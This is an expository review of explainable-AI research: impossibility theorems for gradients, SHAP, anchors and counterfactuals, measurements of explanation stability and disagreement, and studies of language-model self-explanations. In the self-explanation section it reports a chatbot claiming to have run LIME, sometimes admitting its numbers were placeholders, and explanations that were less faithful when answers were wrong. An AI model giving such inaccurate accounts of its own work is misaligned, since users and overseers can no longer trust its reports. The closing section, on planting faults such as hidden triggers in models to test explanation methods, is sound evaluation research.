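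An explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around x₀. The standard is therefore low, and failing it matters more than passing it.

### A straight line and an almost straight line

Suppose the model has one feature and computes f(x) = 2x + 1. At x = 3 its output is 7 and its gradient is 2. A reader who knows the model is a straight line can work out the whole function from these values. At x = 10, for instance, the output must be 21.

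Now suppose the reader knows only that the model is smooth and stays within 0.01 of some straight line. On a graph, nobody would notice the difference, yet the gradient has become uninformative. To see why, consider another candidate, g(x) = x + 4. It also gives 7 at x = 3, but it gives 14 at x = 10. Its gradient is 1, so the explanation seems to exclude it. However, we can repair g by changing it only very close to 3:

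- Between 2.999 and 3.001, use 2x + 1.
- Below 2.998 and above 3.002, use x + 4.
- In the two small gaps, join the pieces smoothly.

The repaired function has the right output and gradient at 3, and it stays well within 0.01 of the line x + 4. It still gives 14 at x = 10, so the reader cannot tell whether the model's output there is 21 or 14. The same repair works for any random sample. A random input almost never equals 3 exactly, so some interval around 3 contains none of the sampled inputs.

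Günther and colleagues extend this argument to all differentiable functions. Limiting the model's steepness does not help, because the slope can still change abruptly at x₀. Gradients become informative once how fast the slope can change is also limited, because a different gradient at x₀ would then mean different outputs nearby.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The same pattern holds for other methods. The theorems assume tables of features that vary continuously, such as income, and explanations computed without error.

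| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with capped steepness and capped change of slope, or a polynomial with capped degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | A tree of capped depth |
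| Anchor, precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of capped depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of capped depth, or a function of capped steepness if the counterfactual's score is also given |
| Closest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

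The proof for SHAP uses the fact that SHAP mixes Ana's feature values with those of other people. Her SHAP values therefore depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features vary continuously, a random applicant almost never has exactly the same income or age as Ana. A deep enough tree can put each sampled applicant in a separate small box and give them any score. Adjusting the scores in some unused region then restores the average, so Ana's SHAP values stay the same.

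A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting the sample takes all of them, none are left for restoring the average, so the SHAP values rule out some trees. This argument requires about as many sample points as leaves, or 8 for a depth of 3 but more than a million for a depth of 20. For trees of realistic depth, SHAP values that count as "informative" can therefore be of very little use in practice.

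SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, provided that the data fill the grid, but this can fail when features are correlated. Günther and colleagues consider the case where two features always have the same value and the reader already knows the model's average output. The data then occupy only the grid's diagonal, and SHAP becomes uninformative. The model's outputs off the diagonal affect the SHAP values but no real cases, so adjusting them can give different models the same explanation. This is a formal proof of the weakness that critics of interventional values pointed out.

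If an anchor has 100% precision, the decision never changes within its region. At 95% precision, the exceptions could be anywhere in the region and could include every point of a given sample. The standard search has a target of only 95%, so it does not establish the 100% precision that the positive result requires.

The closest counterfactual is informative because no closer input can have a different decision. If the smallest change that would get Ben a loan is £15,000 more income, every applicant who differs from him by less than that is also refused. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest. Such a counterfactual gives the decision at one other point, and a complex model could decide differently right next to that point.

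Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors they assume that the rules do not overlap. A deep tree or a flexible function can match each explanation in its own tiny region and take any values elsewhere.

### What the negative results leave open

The definition counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty, which matters most for anchors. If a rule has a precision of 95%, a random applicant to whom it applies has a 95% chance of receiving the same decision. The chance that ten such applicants are all exceptions is about one in ten trillion. The rule is still uninformative under the theorem, because for any ten applicants there is some tree in which all of them are exceptions. Most people would find the 95% useful if the program estimated it on realistic inputs. Günther and colleagues leave a version of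 their framework based on high probability to future research.

The results also concern the whole set of functions that the model might be, rather than the one the bank uses. A trained neural network may curve very little around Ana, in which case its gradient predicts the scores of similar applicants well. But a reader can't tell this from the gradient alone and needs other evidence that the model is simple or smooth.

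Günther and colleagues suggest supplying that evidence with the explanation. For a gradient, they add two numbers: a radius r, and a limit δ on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance within that radius. In the example above, suppose r = 2 and δ = 0.1. The standard bound for such functions is:

|f(x) − [f(x₀) + gradient · (x − x₀)]| ≤ (δ/2) · (x − x₀)²

At x = 4, the gradient predicts 9, and the true output must lie between 8.95 and 9.05. At x = 5, the true output must lie between 10.8 and 11.2. Beyond x = 5, the bound no longer applies. The theorem gives a region of validity and a limit on the error inside it, but it takes r and δ as given, so someone still has to establish them for the actual model.

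Günther and colleagues accept that a developer debugging a model needs less certainty. The developer can also check an uninformative explanation by running the model on more inputs. The paper's theorems do not cover text or language models, so they do not settle what an attribution graph shows about other prompts.

### Eight methods, one approximation

Explanations of the same output often disagree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace this to the neighbourhoods on which the methods fit their surrogates. They show that eight common methods all solve the same problem:

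g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here G is the set of linear surrogates, ξ is the random change that turns x₀ into a perturbation, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the model and the surrogate. E averages over the perturbations. The methods differ only in how they perturb the input and in what the surrogate has to match:

| Method | Perturbations | Surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
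| LIME | Parts on or off, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Parts on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One part at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME | Small random changes to the values | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad, an average of nearby gradients | Small random changes to the values | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the changes shrink to zero | Gradients |
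| Integrated Gradients | All values scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Gradients |

Their "no free lunch" theorem states that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. Let d be the largest error that the best possible surrogate makes on any input. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they find an input where the explanation's error is at least d and build a neighbourhood that contains it.

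The best plain sum for the loan formula is 5 + 30J + 30S − 10D. It is off by 15 points for every applicant, and any other plain sum is off by at least 15 points for somebody, so d is 15 points. Ana's surrogate from the narrowest neighbourhood, −40 + 60J + 60S − 10D, is exact for everyone with a job or savings but off by 60 points for Ben.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It does not show how far from the input the bad neighbourhood lies, so an explanation may still be excellent for every case its reader cares about. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem is trivial. In practice, the theorem is useful as a warning that no explanation can be called best until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

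Han and colleagues use the linear case to choose between methods. They argue that if the model belongs to the same class as the surrogate, the method should recover the model. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficient, 2. The other five methods return 6, the coefficient times the input. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data. But 6 correctly measures something else, which is how much the feature contributes compared with a value of zero.

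Switching a feature on and off can also miss its effect completely. If the model computes sin(πx) and x is 3, the output is 0 both with the feature on and with it off (x = 0), although it varies between −1 and 1 for values in between. Features that are either present or absent have no intermediate values, and for these Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

They also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 inputs, they changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output moved. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Which method wins such a test therefore depends largely on the perturbations the researcher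 chooses.

### Attributions and what-if questions

Han and colleagues show that an explanation fails somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can fail right at the input they are meant to explain. They ask whether someone can use an attribution to answer questions such as "would a higher income raise this applicant's score?" or "does this feature affect the output at all?" Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

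- Completeness: the attributions and the baseline's average output add up to the output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around the input, that part of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models be rich enough. For any behaviour being asked about, the class must include the models that show this behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

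Suppose a reader wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. For any way of reading the attributions:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

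A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the same answer achieves 0 + 1. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

A model that scores applicants on income alone shows why. By completeness, the attribution for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose both are 50, so the attribution is zero. The score could be rising or falling steeply at this applicant's income, because in either case we can choose the scores for much higher or lower incomes so that the average is 50. The same construction works for any other attribution, and linearity extends it to models with more features. A feature with zero attribution may therefore still affect the output, and increasing a feature with positive attribution may not raise it.

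Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that the values cannot guarantee this conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may still do no better than guessing on this narrow question. This is compatible with the result of Günther and colleagues only if "sufficiently small" depends on the model, because for any fixed distance, some differentiable function has a gradient of zero at the input and still changes sharply within that distance.

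Trained models might be better behaved than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied weaker settings. They first took a family of simple functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution does not match the function's direction 25% to 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 inputs per data set, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the model's actual responses with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

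These experiments give some evidence that the theorem matters in practice. But they test SHAP on a question about small changes, whereas SHAP compares an output with a baseline that may be far away.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, run the model on n random values of that feature within a distance δ, and report an effect if any output moves by more than ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never reports an effect that is not there, and:

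sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a feature change of up to 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires knowing L, which describes the model's smoothness. Even when L is known, the impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP, because it holds for models with capped steepness.

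All these results keep the model fixed, whereas *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers several equally good models. It gives a proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, that if features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if every applicant with a job also has a payroll account, one bank's model may use the job and another bank's the account, with identical results for real applicants. Faithful rankings must then differ between the two models.

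### When explanations carry over on average

In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) prove a positive result about methods that fit every local surrogate to the same collection of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained. LIME can draw as many artificial perturbations as it needs, so with enough of them its surrogate will fit the chosen neighbourhood as well as any weighted sum can. Methods that use real inputs have a limited number of them, so a surrogate may fit those inputs but fail on new ones.

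To measure this, Li and colleagues pick a real applicant, take the surrogate for a similar applicant, and square the difference between its prediction and the model's actual score. The average of this quantity is an error, although they call it "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity". Unlike the usual measure, it tests surrogates on realistic inputs rather than on artificial ones. Their theorem bounds it, with high probability, for inputs outside the collection:

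error on new inputs ≤ error on the collection + O(ρ · R · ln m)

Here m is the number of inputs in the collection and R measures how flexible a single surrogate is. For simple surrogates, R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and ranges from 1 if they coincide to √m if they are completely separate. With 10,000 inputs, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, ρ · R ranges from 0.01 if the neighbourhoods coincide to 1 if they are completely separate, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

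Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, so the surrogates generalise better, but a simple surrogate fits a wide neighbourhood less well. In experiments with neural networks on several tabular datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 while the error stayed low. For 10,000 inputs, that would make ρ · R about 0.06. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the collection rose steadily but the error on new inputs fell over part of the range, so a very narrow neighbourhood can make an explanation look more accurate than it is.

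This is consistent with the negative results because Li and colleagues start with more information. They have measured how well the surrogates predict the model on thousands of real inputs, and they ask only whether the predictions are good on average. Günther and colleagues ask what follows with certainty from the explanations alone. The average helps a developer judge whether a method suits a model, but it is less useful to Ana, whose own surrogate may be one of the inaccurate ones.

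The bound also assumes that the model and the neighbourhoods were fixed beforehand using separate data. For images and other inputs with very many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. Existing methods minimise a slightly different error from the one in the theorem, so the theorem applies to them only indirectly.

### How many explanations it takes to check them

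An outsider might try to check the bank's explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many explanations this would take. In their set-up, an auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should agree with the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning they disagree with the model on more than a share γ of their region.

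To check Ana's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside her region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of a million will include only about one. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing procedure that succeeds with a sample of roughly this size, leaving out constants and logarithms:

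n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

The tolerance ε₁ applies to the threshold γ, and ε₂ applies to the estimated share of bad explanations. They also prove that no procedure can do much better in general. For every procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time unless the sample grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This holds even for explanations as simple as anchors, each with a box-shaped region and a single decision.

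How serious this is depends on the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere has a ball around that point as its region, then either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one point in 20,000 with 10 features, and about one in 69 trillion with 30.

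Real data may not look like this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the regions of explanations in use. They think anchors can be checked for tables with few features, which fits the coverage that Ribeiro and colleagues measured. They expect the regions to be extremely small for images, because an explanation of one photograph would apply to almost no other natural photograph. SHAP does not fit their framework, because it is unclear which region or local classifier a set of SHAP values describes. An auditor would first have to decide what the values imply about other applicants.

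The obstacle is having to wait for suitable cases to turn up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore propose an independent auditor with access to the model itself. The auditor could invent applicants inside Ana's region and run the model on them, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Agreement between the explanation and the model within the region would still be only a first requirement, because a bank could choose explanations that closely match its model but mislead people in some other way.

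## Measurements of how stable explanations are and how far they hold

The theorems about other inputs allow for any possible model, including models built to make an explanation fail. Measurements on ordinary trained models show how often explanations change or stop holding. Researchers make these measurements by varying the random seed, the explanation method, the input or the group of people.

### The same input, explained twice

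LIME draws new random perturbations on every run, so its coefficients vary even when the model and the input stay the same. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured this variation for a random forest trained on six features from census records. For each of 250 people, Burger drew a neighbourhood of 1,500 records from the 150 most similar people in the training data and fitted LIME's surrogate to it, then repeated both steps. The feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8% of cases. The two surrogates predicted the forest's output for similar people equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the change. LIME's own sampler covers a much wider area, so its rate may differ.

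Another source of noise in KernelSHAP is the sample used as the baseline. Averaging over a whole population takes too long, so people usually draw a random sample, often of 100 records. Against a population in which half the applicants have a job and half have savings, Ana's job and savings each get 22.5 points. But if 55 of the 100 sampled applicants have a job, 45 have savings and 25 have both, her savings get 25.5 points and her job gets 19.5. Another sample could just as easily give her job more points than her savings.

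In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often such changes happen. They explained each prediction five times, each with a different sample of 100 records, and compared the top three features in all ten pairs of runs. They counted a pair as different if the two lists disagreed by more than a reference level, which they derived from simulated rankings that varied randomly around a common order. The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data and the least stable of the five model types.

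| Data set | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

In one example, the network confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. One run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. Another gave savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

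The SHAP values themselves hardly changed between runs, and the distance between two complete lists of values almost never exceeded its reference level. But several features often had similar values, so small shifts were enough to change their order. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature that usually came first did so in 96% to 97% of runs, but on Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed about the first feature 43% of the time. An applicant who receives only the three main reasons cannot recognise a near tie, which a developer could see from the full list of values.

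Explanations of confident predictions were usually more stable than those of borderline ones, but for several models on the Give Me Some Credit data set they were less stable. Retraining the model with a new random seed also changed the explanations. The seed usually affected them more than the choice of sample did on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones.

One remedy is to replace the random sample with a fixed summary of the population, such as the centres of clusters. Repeated runs then nearly agree, but the resulting explanations often differ from those that use all the training data as the baseline. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data set, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons when the baseline was cluster centres and in 6% when it was a random sample. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting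 the spread. This is slow for a large batch, since a single run over the data set's 9,000 test records took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S chip.

### The same input, explained by different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. They based their measures of disagreement on interviews with data scientists, who cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but not the exact numbers. The first four measures use only the k most important features in each explanation.

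| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position and with the same sign |
| Rank correlation | How similarly the explanations order a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1 |
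| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

Two correct explanations can disagree on these measures. Ana's LIME surrogate gives a past default a coefficient of −10, while her SHAP value for the same feature is +5. With k = 3, feature agreement is 1 but sign agreement is 2/3. The two numbers are consistent because a default would lower Ana's score by ten points, and her clean record puts her five points above the average.

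For tabular data, Krishna and colleagues used German Credit and records of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. On the COMPAS data, the explanation methods agreed more on which features were in the top five than on their order. But the data had only seven features, so any two top-five lists had to share at least three, and feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. When they compared how the methods ordered all seven features in explanations of a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants.

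The methods disagreed more on text. The researchers trained a neural network to sort sentences from news articles by topic and compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

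Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because the team ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, as Han and colleagues' analysis of linear models predicts. Two explanations can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that both are right.

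*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much the methods disagree. This training produces a different model, so it cannot show which explanation of the original model was correct.

### Slightly different inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measured the largest change in the explanation E, relative to the change in the input, among inputs x′ close to x:

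L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The methods of the time did poorly by this standard, but a large change in an explanation can be correct. If an applicant's savings disappear, a job no longer adds anything to the loan score, so a good explanation should change too.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested explanations of models that classify malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar, using data with 253 records and 83 features. They added slight random noise to each of 30 test records ten times and compared the explanations before and after. A score of 1 means that the explanation did not change.

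| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.74 |

SHAP was more stable on the two tree models, where TreeSHAP needs no sampling. The test does not separate the effect of the noise on LIME's scores from LIME's ordinary variation between runs.

The highest stability score in the table is misleading because an explanation that contains no information can still score well. For some records that XGBoost classified with near certainty, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero, and an explanation that is always zero is perfectly stable. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the zeros to the model's overconfidence, but a numerical fault seems more likely, since SHAP values should add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.

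### Distance from the explained input

Surrogates usually come with one fidelity score for the whole neighbourhood. Burger shows that this score can be much better than the surrogate's fit near the input. The experiment used artificial data with two features and a small neural network that sorted points into two classes. For each of 50 points, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to 3,000 perturbations and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

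Burger also compares the surrogate with a trivial predictor that always gives the model's average output in that neighbourhood:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error / trivial predictor's squared error)

A skill of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than the trivial predictor.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test perturbations | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
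|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Most perturbations lay far from the point being explained, so they dominated both the fit and the overall score. The error close to the point was twice the overall error. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average.

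All 50 points lay where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 49% and 51%. A model's output often changes quickly there, so the fit may be better where the network is more certain. The neighbourhood was also wide, and narrower ones usually improve the fit. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues on wine data, LIME's typical error in explaining a simple probability model was 0.652 at the default width and 0.009 at a width of 0.1.

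A good fidelity score is also of little use if the perturbed records could not exist. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and 73% of the results were physically impossible. Most had a negative value for capital gain or capital loss. Many people have zero for both, and noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of the records generated from these people. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, because noise around zero still produces negative numbers. Drawing whole records from similar real people produced no impossible cases, but this requires access to the data.

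LIME's own sampler did better with a different set of six features that left out capital gains and losses, with only 0.2% of its perturbations being impossible. But a detector flagged 36% of the perturbations as unlike the real data, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen.

Surrogates with similar fidelity can rank different features highest. When Burger shuffled each feature separately within a neighbourhood of real records, the top feature changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% for a simple redraw, but the surrogate's error on similar real people stayed almost the same. Burger therefore recommends reporting fidelity, the validity of the perturbations and sensitivity to sampling separately rather than as one score.

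### Different groups of people

An average over a population can hide a bad fit for one group in the same way. For example, Ana's surrogate from the narrowest neighbourhood is 60 points too low for applicants with neither a job nor savings and exact for everyone else. If 5% of a bank's applicants have neither, the surrogate's average error is only three points.

In *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps in fidelity between protected groups, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. Fidelity differed significantly between groups across two types of model and four explanation methods. Training the surrogates to perform well for the worst-served group reduced the gap in some settings but not in all. A bank could therefore use one method for all its customers and still give some groups less accurate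 explanations than others. If the bank records group membership, it can easily check for this by computing the usual fidelity score separately for each group.

### Stating or widening the region of validity

Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) try to find how far an existing explanation holds. The user sets a minimum fidelity, and the algorithm runs the model on inputs around the explained one to search for the largest box in which the explanation meets that minimum with high probability. This would supply the kind of radius that Günther and colleagues take as given. The search needs many extra runs of the model for each explanation, and the sample can miss a small region where the model behaves differently. The box also extends equally far in every feature, so the inputs it covers depend on how the user scales, for example, income relative to age.

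Amoukou and Brunel start with regions and then explain each one. Their method, R-LOCO, has four steps:

1. For each feature, train another model without it.
2. For each record, measure how much the prediction gets worse when that feature is missing.
3. Group records for which the same features matter.
4. Give all members of a group the group's average as their explanation.

In the loan example, suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Without knowing about jobs, the best possible prediction is 20 + 30·S − 10·D. For applicants with savings, this is always 30 points too high or too low, a squared error of 900. For applicants without savings it is exact. The importance of each feature is therefore:

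| Applicant has | Job | Savings | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings (Ana) | 900 | 900 | 25 |
| Savings only | 900 | 0 | 25 |
| Job only | 0 | 900 | 25 |
| Neither (Ben) | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Unlike SHAP, R-LOCO correctly gives a job no importance for Ben. The table clearly shows the four regions of the formula.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial functions that apply different formulas in different regions. They counted how many of the features that mattered for an input appeared at the top of its explanation.

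| Function | R-LOCO | SHAP | LIME | One ranking for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 97% | 41% | 53% | 50% |
| Curved formulas | 86% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Products of features | 67% | 44% | 44% | 50% |

These functions suit a method that looks for regions. On two real data sets with XGBoost models, R-LOCO was generally better than SHAP at finding features whose removal hurt the predictions, but another regional method sometimes did slightly better.

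R-LOCO needs one extra model per feature, but new explanations are fast once those models are trained. It assumes that the effects of the features roughly add up within each region. It also has trouble with correlated features. If the bank records payroll accounts as well as jobs, a model trained without the job feature can use the account instead, and the job then appears unimportant. The basic form of R-LOCO also ignores direction, so it cannot distinguish a region where a feature raises the output from one where the feature lowers it by the same amount. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to fix this.

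In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) directly test whether explanations of image models recur. They explain a classification with a minimal set of concepts, such as "harbour" for a ship. One kind of explanation lists concepts that are enough to preserve the model's answer when all others are erased from its internal representation. The other lists concepts whose erasure changes the answer.

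One test of how stable these explanations are starts with images that the model treats in the same way, such as cats that it classifies correctly, and splits them at random into two sets. Each set gives a list of its K most frequent explanations. The score is the number of explanations that appear in both lists, divided by the number of distinct explanations across the two. If four of the top five match, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. In most cases, the most frequent explanations were stable across the two sets. For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image.

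This is good evidence that some explanations apply beyond a single image, but only among images with the same classification. Many of the less frequent explanations applied to just a few images. Some of the most common explanations also made little sense, such as "fairy" and "coal" for pictures of farmland. The search takes a lot of computation, and some combinations of algorithms found nothing within ten hours. To keep it manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer. They also choose the 150 to 300 concepts in advance, so the explanations cannot include any others.

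### Asking a language model to explain itself

One can also ask a language model for its reasons, which takes much less computation. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with post-hoc methods. The task was to decide whether two records, such as camera listings from two shops, describe the same thing. They used ten data sets and three models: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

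The first test removed the features an explanation ranked highest, in steps from 10% to 90% of all features, and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell. A faithful ranking should produce a steep fall and therefore a small area under the accuracy curve. When the features were whole fields of a record, the area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for post-hoc methods. The second test checked whether the changes an explanation proposed reversed the model's answer. They did so 63% to 81% of the time for self-explanations and 82% to 100% of the time for post-hoc methods.

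Both tests favour post-hoc methods because these methods choose features by changing the input and recording the model's response. One such method, CERTA, scored 100% in the second test, but it searches for changes until the answer flips. Even so, a self-explanation that names the wrong features or proposes a change with no effect is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. *Mind the Gap* reports similar results for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three other classification tasks. The models' self-explanations largely matched human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models made their decisions.

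Self-explanations also depended on the wording of the request. Teofili and colleagues asked for explanations with three prompts and compared the resulting rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. For Claude, two of the three prompts produced much less faithful explanations when its answer was wrong, which is when a developer most needs faithful ones. The faithfulness of post-hoc explanations hardly depended on whether the answer was right.

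The researchers also asked each model 20 times how it had arrived at its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula for the weights, but in some answers it said the numbers were placeholders. Llama described a different procedure from one record to the next.

A self-explanation takes a single run of the model, whereas a post-hoc method needs a run for every perturbation. Teofili and colleagues combine the two in a method called ELLMER, which collects self-explanations from the three prompts, keeps the features that appear in them most often, and runs a post-hoc method on those features alone. The results were almost as good as those of the full post-hoc methods. According to the paper's abstract, ELLMER reduces computation by up to a factor of ten, but the experiments section gives a factor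 of ten to a hundred. The method depends on the self-explanations including the features that matter, because the post-hoc step considers no others.

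## Experiments with faults planted in the model

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary neural network responds to, so when two explanations of the same output disagree, researchers have no known answer to check them against. To create one, they plant a fault by training a model to rely on a known feature, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray. They then check whether explanations of single outputs reveal it.

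### Why plant a fault

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, explain why tests on ordinary models are inadequate. Comparing an explanation with human judgement is unreliable, because a doctor may look at the tissue while the model relies on a watermark. Removing the features an explanation ranks highest can also mislead, because removing one feature may not change the output if another is enough to produce it.

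Planting a fault in a model gives researchers a known answer against which to check an explanation. The fault can be a spurious cue (a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but is unrelated to the task), wrong labels, the use of a protected attribute such as race, or a hidden trigger that causes a particular output. A good experiment also needs a clean model for comparison, since a method that always reports a fault would otherwise score perfectly. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an early benchmark, compared pairs of models in this way and found that some methods were more likely than others to rate irrelevant features as important.

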